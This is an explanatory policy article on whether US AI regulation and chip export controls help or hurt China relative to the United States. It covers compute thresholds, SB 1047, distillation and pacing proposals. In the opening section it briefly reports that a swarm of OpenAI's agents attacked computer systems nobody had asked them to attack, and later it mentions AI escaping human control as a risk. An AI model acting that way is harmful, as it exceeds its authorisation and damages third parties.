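# Regulating AI at home and restricting compute abroad: does it help or hinder a rival country?

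## Compute, frontier models and the two kinds of restriction

Governments that want to influence who builds the most capable AI models can restrict companies under their own jurisdiction, for example by requiring safety tests before a release. They can also restrict what a rival country can buy, chiefly the specialised chips that AI runs on. A country that slows its own developers may lose ground to a rival that does not, but it may gain time to be careful if it also keeps chips from that rival. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, because American companies build the strongest models and Chinese companies come next.

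On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, backed the call. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, responded on CNN the next day, saying "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). President Trump told reporters in Ireland the same day that "whoever wins AI wins" (Womack, 2026, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*).

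Johnson was arguing against more than Amodei had asked for. Amodei wanted "pacing", which means advancing more slowly than possible but not halting. Senator Bernie Sanders, not Amodei, proposed a pause until Congress creates an oversight agency, as Phillips (2026) notes in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*. Johnson did not object to companies slowing themselves. Two days later he named independent auditors and transparency as useful guardrails, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). The remaining dispute is whether the government should make companies slow down or help them do it together. A company that slows alone can lose customers to the others, and Amodei expects some forms of coordination between competitors to run into legal trouble without government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts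 that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it.

### Compute and what it pays for

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts both the main training run and later fine-tuning. Many companies don't publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run or, if those are unknown, from the model's benchmark scores.

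Developers keep buying compute because more of it has reliably produced better models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) review the "scaling laws" that describe this pattern in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. As compute, data and model size grow, a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, though its skill at any particular task is harder to forecast. Since 2010 the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year. The highest estimate so far, from Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached.

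Such numbers are easier to grasp as money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert them with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates below assume an Nvidia chip that has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. They also assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35% of that peak. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 112 million chip-hours, which is about seven weeks on 100,000 chips, and costs roughly $170 million to $340 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much.

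The final training run accounts for only a small part of what a company spends on research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of the models it released. The rest went to smaller experiments, artificial training data and models that never came out. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. A rival that can learn from the leader which ideas work need not pay for all the ideas that failed, so it should be able to put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

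AI developers need compute for inference, the running of finished models for users, as well as for research. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, about seventeen times the figure two years earlier. During 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and half to inference. A chip shortage therefore restricts both uses, while a cap on research lets a company keep its products running.

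### Why governments can reach chips

AI development also needs data, algorithms and talented people, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the input governments can most easily control. Once someone has published a training method, any number of people can copy it and use it at the same time. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one company can use at a time, and it sits in a building whose electricity use is recorded.

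Frontier training is hard to hide because it takes so many chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and the largest data centres cover several football fields. Whoever holds the chips can shut a user out, if need be by pulling the plug. And a regulator can count chips and look up their speed, which nobody can do with the talent of a research team. Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on these properties and on how few suppliers there are:

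| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but the last column explains much of the interest in chips. A finished model runs on far less hardware than its training took, and its weights can be stolen. Finding every copy after a theft is nearly impossible, so control has to come earlier, while the developer still needs a large data centre to train the model.

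The supply of these chips depends on very few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, buys those machines and manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips (those at 10 nanometres and below), and Samsung had the rest. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics processors for data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated compute rental outside China.

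Some of this has loosened. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of their hardware, now also rent from Oracle and CoreWeave. Broadcom, which helps Google build its own AI chip, the TPU, doubled its shipments of TPU compute in one quarter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But TSMC makes TPUs too, so the manufacturing bottleneck remains. That bottleneck is outside the United States, which therefore needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Taiwan.

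Control over chips is also incomplete. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of them to China through Malaysia. Regulators also need operators' records, because a satellite image may show a data centre but cannot show what its machines are computing. Still, chips are very unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of the compute delivered worldwide since 2022 at 72%, and China's at about 10%.

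### Outward and inward restrictions

Outward restrictions target the rival country. The best-known are the American export controls of 7 October 2022, which barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. They also covered the machines and software for making such chips, so that China could not replace the imports with its own production as quickly. Chinese companies could still rent the chips by the hour from cloud providers. "Know your customer" rules address this by requiring cloud companies to identify foreign clients who rent very large amounts of compute. Governments can also control the export of model weights, because anyone who has the weights can use the model without paying to train it.

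Inward restrictions apply to developers at home. Governments can require them to report large training runs, test models before release, or guard model weights against theft. A stricter measure would cap the compute a company may use to make its models more capable. Most of these rules cover only the largest models or companies, so regulators need a way to identify them.

Whether a restriction applies at home or abroad does not determine which country gains from it. A domestic rule requiring developers to secure their model weights costs them money, yet it may do more to preserve a national lead than many export controls, because a rival that steals a model gets the results of the research without paying for it. Export controls can also hurt the country that imposes them. American chip companies lose a large market, and China has responded with its own export controls on raw materials for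 chipmaking. Claims that regulation helps China or that export controls hurt it therefore need to be checked separately for each measure.

### How compute thresholds work

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set it at 10^26 operations. A company that planned or began a larger training run had to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, where a small model might already be dangerous, the threshold was 10^23. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25, to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI explains. Training compute is convenient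 for regulators because a company knows roughly how much it will use before the model exists, while tests of what the model can do have to wait until it has been trained.

Few companies train models near these thresholds. By the arithmetic above, one run at the American threshold costs a few hundred million dollars, and the experiments that lead up to it cost several times more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) found only two publicly available models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, and about thirty above 10^25. The seven models with the highest estimates today all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Universities and small start-ups are exempt in practice, which supporters consider the main merit of thresholds. It also means that the burden falls on the companies that compete with China at the frontier.

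One way a fixed threshold goes out of date is that it catches more models as training budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 will exceed the American threshold of 10^26. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is already about nine times the American threshold and 94 times the European one. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would avoid this problem, covering a steady 14 to 16 models in the median forecast.

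Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below a compute threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need about 10^25 in a little over two years, and a rule set at 10^26 will miss it. Researchers try to account for this with "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for the quality of the algorithms. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) adds that small models, trained on less data, can also set a capability frontier of their own. The final training run of GPT-5, a leading model, also used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats compute as a first filter to pick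 out the models that need a closer look.

A cap on research compute would partly avoid this problem by counting all of a company's work instead of a single training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log its workloads in chip-hours, sort them into work that makes models more capable and work that does not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In the paper's hypothetical example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and much of the difference goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the line between capabilities research and other research is hard to draw, and that companies would have reason to blur it. Even if companies reported honestly, the cap would limit only chip-hours, so a company that found better algorithms could still progress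 faster without exceeding it. Better algorithms could also speed up a foreign rival that is short of chips.

### Where the positions divide

People who agree on all of this still reach opposite conclusions about policy, largely because they answer these questions differently:

- How much do Chinese developers owe to American ones? If they lean heavily on American models and research, a slowdown in the United States slows them too. If they do not, it simply lets them catch up.
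- Have chip controls widened the gap between the best American and Chinese models, and will they go on working? A government can afford caution only if it has a lead to spend. If the controls mainly push China to build its own chip industry, the argument for selling chips gets stronger.
- How much speed does regulation cost? Reporting duties for a handful of rich companies may cost almost none, whereas a cap on research compute exists in order to slow them.
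- If the United States held back, would China race on, restrain itself for reasons of its own, or agree to a deal that both sides could verify?
- Does a lead of some months decide anything lasting? Trump's remark in Ireland assumes that somebody wins. Critics of the race framing doubt that there is a finish line.

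## The case that restricting AI at home hands the lead to China

Opponents of limits on American AI developers usually give their argument in a sentence or two, as Johnson and Trump did in September 2026. Spelled out, it rests on five premises:

1. The American lead over China is short, so a modest delay can use it up.
2. Rules slow the companies that have to follow them.
3. China will not slow down in return.
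4. The country that leads in AI gains military and economic power over the others.
5. A country that loses the lead will struggle to win it back.

If all five are true, a government that restrains its own developers gives China a lasting advantage and gains little safety, since a Chinese company will build the dangerous model anyway.

The damage depends on how much a rule slows companies down. Suppose the lead is L months, regulated companies keep a share s of their old speed, and China advances as fast as American companies used to. After t months:

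remaining lead = L − (1 − s) × t

If the lead were, for example, six months, a complete halt would erase it in six months, while a rule that made companies 10% slower would take five years. The argument is therefore much stronger against a moratorium than against a lighter rule such as a duty to publish safety tests, and the people who make it do not always say which kind of restriction they mean.

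### Who makes the argument

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes his claim that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump assumes that rules cripple companies and that the lead is decisive. But he has not objected to every intervention. In the same posts, he boasted that he had stopped Anthropic from doing "potentially bad" things, and his administration had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models.

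Johnson told CNN that government regulation could "smother American innovation", Murphy reports. Two days later, according to Reuters, he warned that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, with "serious national security implications for every American family". He assumes that the edge is small enough to lose and that China would not pause its own work. He did not explain why the United States could not catch up afterwards.

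Representative Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, has argued this at greater length. In the committee's *Chairman Babin Commends Trump Administration's AI Announcement*, from January 2025, he blamed "overregulation and the threat of overregulation" for slowing progress. A year later, in The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that if America gave up its leadership, China could set the rules for the systems behind the American economy, infrastructure and military. In July, in the Washington Examiner's *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), he called for removing barriers instead of putting "new obstacles in front of American innovators". His bill would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for preparing government data for AI training.

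Babin says that leadership "is never guaranteed", which is a weaker claim than saying the lead is short. In his July article, he also puts venture capital investment in American AI companies at about $194 billion in 2025, roughly three quarters of the world total. A country with that share of investment should be able to absorb some delay.

Other proponents state more fully the premises that these three only touch on. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana said the leading nation would set the terms of the world economy and "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Waller wrote in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* that "Falling behind may mean never catching up". But the premise about power does not settle domestic policy. Two weeks after the hearing, Banks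 made the same case at an event on export controls, where the remedy discussed was keeping American technology out of Chinese hands.

Investors had used the argument two years earlier. In August 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener that his AI safety bill, SB 1047, would hinder investment and weaken America's position as the global leader in technology. The firm also launched a campaign website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm relied almost entirely on the premise that rules slow companies, and left readers to work out why China would benefit.

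### How a rule could cost the lead

The simplest way regulation could hand China the lead is by delaying releases. A company that must finish tests before it releases a model earns nothing from that model in the meantime, and its customers may go elsewhere. If the tests take two months for every model, each release comes two months later than it otherwise would. The delay stays at two months unless the lost revenue also slows research.

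Legal uncertainty may do more harm than a known delay because companies cannot plan around it. A developer who does not know which harms a court will blame on its model may withhold the model or never start building it. In a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, Midha predicted that legal risk would crush open-source AI research in the United States. He thought large companies could cope because they have armies of lawyers and lobbyists, which academics and small companies lack.

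Companies face more uncertainty if each of the fifty states writes its own AI law. A company that sells nationwide has to comply with all of them, and where they conflict it may have to design its product to meet the strictest. But a single federal law, even a demanding one, would solve this problem. The objection to separate state laws is therefore about who should regulate, and it supports the case against regulation only if Congress doesn't replace those laws with a federal one.

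Talent and capital can also move. Midha expected most start-ups to relocate to friendlier "states or countries", but an engineer who leaves San Francisco for Austin is a loss to California, not to the United States. Such moves can help China only if people or money leave the country, or if investors put their money into something other than AI. a16z's letter at least raises the second possibility.

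Finally, restrictions could push developers toward Chinese models. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that one way to win is to own the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Amodei's proposals include tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw weights that the public has already downloaded. If American companies stop publishing weights for this reason, developers will turn to Chinese models. Leavy cites three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, a Chinese model.

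Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Leavy also says that China already leads in open-weight models, and it took that lead without any American law of the kind he fears. His argument is better read as a warning that such a law would make the lead harder to win back. He does identify a loss that the usual picture of a race leaves out, because China could gain influence through open-weight models even if the best models remained American.

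### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI turned the argument into specific requests when Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, sent the White House fifteen pages of proposals for its AI Action Plan. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released its R1 model. Lehane rated R1 as at best equal to several American models, but took it as a sign that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". Few others who make this argument state its premise of a short lead so plainly.

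Lehane argued that China has an advantage because its state can marshal money, energy and talent quickly, and can press countries that want its infrastructure funds to adopt its AI. He said China also benefits from laws that democracies impose on themselves, above all American state laws on AI and limits on the use of copyrighted work.

Lehane proposed pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, and he pointed out that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed that companies share information about risks with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis. Those that did would get protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. As an example of such a rule, he cited SB 1047,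 which California's governor had vetoed six months before.

The figure of 781 counts proposals and does not show how many would pass or affect a frontier developer. OpenAI had also changed its position. In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) said that a clear federal framework of AI regulation would *help* the United States keep its advantage over China. Seven months later, the company wanted the federal framework to be optional. It cited competition with China both times, so competition alone is not enough to determine how strict a federal law should be.

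The other request concerned fair use, the American copyright doctrine that permits some uses of protected work without the owner's consent. Lehane argued that training qualifies because models extract patterns and do not reproduce the works. The European Union lets copyright owners opt out, and Britain was considering the same. Lehane wrote that Chinese developers would use the material regardless of the law, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

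Part of this argument is persuasive. An American court can stop OpenAI from training on a novel far more easily than it can stop DeepSeek, so a ban would bind only the American side and give authors little protection. But that doesn't show that America would lose the race. Lehane himself attributes much of AI progress to compute, including the compute used to run models, and he wanted to keep strict controls on chip sales to China. A company that lost on fair use could also still buy licences to the data. Lehane would presumably reply, as he does about Europe, that unpredictable access hurts small newcomers most. That is a fair point about competition among American companies, but a weaker one about China. OpenAI was also defending itself against copyright suits, so it had a financial stake in the question.

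### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was an early political test of the argument. The bill covered models that took at least 10^26 operations to train and cost at least $100 million, and modified versions on which another company had spent at least $10 million. It would have applied to any company doing business in California, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely and to have a written safety protocol, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The developer would then have had to submit its safety plans to the state attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model under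 the developer's direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The shutdown requirement also applied only to models that the developer directly controlled. This weakens Midha's warning about open-source research, because a developer does not control the copies that other people have downloaded.

OpenAI was the other prominent opponent, besides a16z, that brought up China. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Californian Democrat, on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted companies, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. They could have avoided the bill by withholding their models from California,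 but they would have lost one of the richest markets in the world.

Wiener answered the same day in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He observed that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill, and said it only asked companies to carry out safety tests they had already promised. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, also supported the bill. Their support does not show that the bill's costs were low, but it does show that people who had worked in national security could examine the bill and not conclude that it would give China an advantage.

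Many opponents of SB 1047 didn't use the China argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature, said it would duplicate federal work, and raised concerns about small businesses that rely on open-source models. The House Science Committee Democrats objected that the standards and evaluations needed to carry it out were still underdeveloped. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, accused a16z of running a misleading campaign but said other critics, such as Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, had argued in good faith.

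Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His reasons, given in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), differed from those of a16z and OpenAI. He questioned whether cost and computation were the right test, rather than a system's actual risks. He also thought that a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Neither objection concerns China. A law that met his objections might well have covered more companies than SB 1047 did, which a16z did not want.

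The lobbying may still have influenced him. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, an opponent's celebration of the veto, credited Martin Casado and Marc Andreessen of a16z and Garry Tan, who had organised the start-up accelerator Y Combinator against the bill. But the veto does not show that SB 1047 would have made the United States lose its lead, and nobody can check because the bill never took effect.

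### Do the premises carry the conclusion?

The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who gives each an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give only a 33% chance that all five are true. People who make this argument can fairly object that the premises are connected. For instance, China is less likely to slow down if AI really does bring military power. They can also say that even a one-in-three chance of losing a contest this important is worth avoiding. That is reasonable, but they are then weighing risks, and must also weigh the dangers of unregulated AI.

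The premise that the American lead is short is also in tension with the premise that a lost lead can't be regained. If the lead is short because China has caught up so quickly, the United States could presumably catch up too. The best reply is that AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI, which is partly why Amodei wants to slow down. On that view, whoever has the best models improves fastest, and a gap that takes months to close today may later be impossible to close. This is a serious argument, but it is a forecast, and it makes the premise about a lost lead depend on the same acceleration that worries the people calling for a slowdown.

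The argument is also weak in assuming that slower release means slower research. A company that has to wait three months before it can sell a model can use the model during that time to build the next one. Its public products fall behind, but its position at the frontier hardly changes. Supporters of the argument answer that sales pay for research and that influence abroad comes from models people can use, which is Leavy's point about Qwen. Their case is stronger against Amodei, who wants capabilities themselves to advance more slowly.

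How much the other rules cost is a question for evidence, but OpenAI's own submission suggests that money matters less than time. Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the *logarithm* of the resources that go into it, which means that each equal step up takes ten times as much. Suppose compliance ate up a tenth of a company's training compute, which would be an enormous bill for paperwork and audits. With training compute growing 4.3-fold a year, the company would reach any given level only 26 days late:

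ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln(4.3) ≈ 0.072 years

A mandatory three-month wait before training could begin would delay a company by the full three months. People who want to show that a rule endangers the lead should therefore look for waiting periods in it. They could add that a company's scarcest resource is its best researchers' attention, which this calculation leaves out.

If China will not slow down, the voluntary slowdown Johnson accepts would lose as much ground as a compulsory one. He could reply that companies can speed up again as soon as a Chinese rival comes close, while Congress may take years to repeal a law. But a law could expire on a fixed date or when the US lead shrinks below a set size. Johnson also told reporters he was sure that Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, would need to "make commitments to one another" on AI. If he expects China to keep such commitments, he does not fully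 believe that it will race on regardless.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that restricting AI at home has a downside. To conclude that the government should not do it, one must also think that losing the lead is worse than whatever the rule would prevent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this explicitly when he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*. Trump reaches the same conclusion by denying that there is anything to prevent. In RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he dismisses the idea that AI will take over as "another Hoax". Altman disagrees with both, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

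Bessent's side can answer Altman without calling the danger a hoax. If an AI system that escapes human control threatens everyone, it threatens Americans just as much when a Chinese company builds it, and American restraint will not have prevented it. This argument assumes that Chinese companies could build such a system without American models to learn from.

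## The case that slowing American labs also slows Chinese ones

If Chinese companies make part of their progress by copying American ones, they will have less to copy when American companies slow down. A rule that binds only companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would then also slow Chinese companies, which American law does not reach. People who warn that American restraint hands China the lead assume that China's speed is fixed, which may be wrong.

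A September 2026 analysis, summarised in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), compared the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who has to slow down when the boat does. The comparison overstates the case, because a water skier has no engine, while Chinese companies have their own researchers, data and chips. They would keep advancing, but more slowly, and the strength of the argument depends on how much more slowly.

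The present gap between American and Chinese models does not show whether slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones. A country could be six months behind whether it had copied everything or invented everything, but an American halt would eventually stop it only if it had copied. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States.

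*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead in AI at about four to eight months. But it estimates that if American companies stopped altogether, Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Covering four to eight months of American progress in a year means moving at between a third and two thirds of the present American speed. That is a large reduction, but China would still catch up. The estimate is a judgement by people who favour pacing and who call their proposals tentative.

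### Leader and follower in numbers

A toy model makes the argument easier to check. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the leader advances g units of capability a year. The follower advances h units by its own efforts, plus k times the distance d between them, because a more distant leader offers more to copy:

follower's yearly progress = h + k × d

As long as the follower is slower than the leader, the distance grows, which gives the follower more to copy and speeds it up. The distance settles when both move equally fast, so that g = h + k × d, or

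d = (g − h) ÷ k

With g = 12, h = 4 and k = 1, the lead settles at 8 units. The leader advances one unit a month, so the follower is 8 months behind. On a chart of test scores the two would look equally fast, although the follower copies two thirds of its progress. Keeping h at 4 and changing the other numbers gives these results:

| | g | k | Lead in units | Lead in months | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
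| Full speed | 12 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Leader at half speed | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Half speed, copying half as effective | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Full speed, copying half as effective | 12 | 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 12 |

Halving America's speed eventually halves China's too, but it also cuts the American lead from eight months to four. If China's speed were fixed, the lead would disappear after sixteen months of half-speed American development. If the slowdown also makes copying half as effective, China stays eight months behind.

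The follower overtakes if g drops below h, which in this example is a third of the leader's old speed. If the leader halts completely, the follower needs ln(12 ÷ 4) ÷ 1 ≈ 1.1 years, or about 13 months, to draw level. At the follower's old speed, it would have needed only 8 months. The 13 months is close to the year that Lifland and colleagues expect, but the match is a coincidence of the round numbers used here and isn't evidence for their estimate.

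The table shows the steady state, which takes time to reach. During the first six months at half speed, the leader covers 3 units instead of 6. The follower still has plenty of earlier American work to copy, and covers about 5.4. A brief slowdown therefore hardly slows China, and the American lead shrinks by most of the amount that opponents of a slowdown predict. The water-skier argument works only for a slowdown that lasts well beyond a few months.

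A government can also make copying harder without slowing anyone at home. In the toy model, this eventually doubles the lead to 16 months, though after a year the lead is only about 11 months. So people who oppose any slowdown can still support rules against copying, as the Trump administration does. Anthropic has suggested that action against distillation and the evasion of chip controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it has a commercial interest in such action because it sells models that others copy. These rules alone would not slow China permanently, because the follower eventually moves as fast as the leader again, though from further behind.

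### How American progress reaches Chinese companies

Distillation gets the most attention. A company sends a stronger model a large number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model to produce similar ones. American developers restrict who may use their models and from where, so the questions often pass through "transfer stations", relays that hide the sender. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Washington think tank SCSP, describes these relays. It adds that the Chinese company MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Anthropic's model Claude within a day of its release. A follower that depended on the leader's latest work would behave this way. If Anthropic had released the model three months later, MiniMax would have had to wait that much longer to use it.

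Distillation of this kind only works on models that outsiders can use. A rule that delayed releases but not research would therefore limit what copiers could distill, but the labs would lose sales.

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to query the model or use a relay. Theft would eliminate the lead immediately, at least until the leader finished its next model, whereas distillation reduces it gradually. An American slowdown doesn't prevent theft, but it leaves a less capable model to steal.

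Algorithms are even easier to take, since a method that saves a company a great deal of compute may fit on a few pages. Spies can copy it, and employees who return to China can bring it with them. If the research is published, Chinese companies can simply read it. This complicates a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to make companies devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, perhaps eventually 25%, and publish the results and most of the code. Publication discourages companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research, because competitors would benefit, but those competitors include Chinese companies. Lifland and colleagues would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design, and they are more reluctant to have the United States publish all its AI research outside an international deal.

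Chinese companies can also buy training environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task many times and a scoring program rewards its successful attempts. An environment consists of the task and the scoring, for example a broken program to repair and a set of tests that it must pass. tilmanr and Schaeffer count bought environments among the capabilities that derive from the United States. Environments probably depend less on the most advanced American models than distillation does, since a model can practise tasks that no American model has mastered.

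American models are also useful as research tools. An engineer in Beijing with access to one can use it to write code and analyse experiments, even without training anything on its answers. Whether an American slowdown would reduce this help depends heavily on the form it takes. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as one option, that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for their AI research. They expect the public to get new models before the developers' own researchers may use them, and welcome this because it gives society time to react. The rule would also let a Chinese company with a relay account use the newest American model for its research months before the model's developers could use it for theirs.

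tilmanr and Schaeffer put smuggled chips on the same list. That is right about where the chips come from, but a chip already in China trains models just as fast when American companies slow down. In the toy model it adds to h, not to k. The share of Chinese capability that derives from America is therefore larger than the share that an American slowdown would take away.

### Rules that make copying harder

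Supporters of a slowdown also have reason to want less copying, since it can make up for slower development at home. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argues that a wider gap between American and Chinese labs would give American companies time to slow down and test their models more thoroughly.

The obvious rule against theft is to require AI companies to secure their model weights. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed five security levels for weights. The lowest protects against amateurs, and the highest against the most determined operations by the most capable states. A law could require a company to reach a given level before it trains a model above a given capability. Lifland and colleagues think that American companies are far from able to keep out a state. If they are right, racing to superhuman AI could give China the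 same system shortly afterwards. A country that slowed its research while hurrying to improve its security might even end up with a larger lead. In the toy model, halving the speed of research increases the lead only if k falls by more than half.

Better security doesn't prevent distillation, because the company copying the model gets access as a customer. Developers would have to check who their customers are. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would impose know-your-customer rules on cloud providers and restrict rentals by companies tied to China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports it. But the bill covers access to computing power, and a company can put questions to Claude without renting the chips behind it, so developers would need similar checks on their own accounts.

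The main proposal against distillation is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced on 15 April 2026. It protects closed-source American models, those whose weights the developer keeps private. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains its main provisions:

- Within 180 days, the government would have to determine which foreign companies have extracted capabilities from American models, and who runs the networks of fraudulent accounts that help them. It would publish a list of the attackers and update its assessment every year for three years.
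- A committee of officials would vote on whether to put these companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. It could also list certain affiliates in which they own a majority.
- The president could freeze their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many American sanctions, but would not have to.

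Just Security defends leaving the decision on sanctions to the president. It argues that a threat that can be withdrawn gives Chinese companies a reason to stop, whereas automatic sanctions would leave the government nothing to bargain with. The bill would also set up a confidential channel for developers to report attacks. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031, which is little for a programme of this kind.

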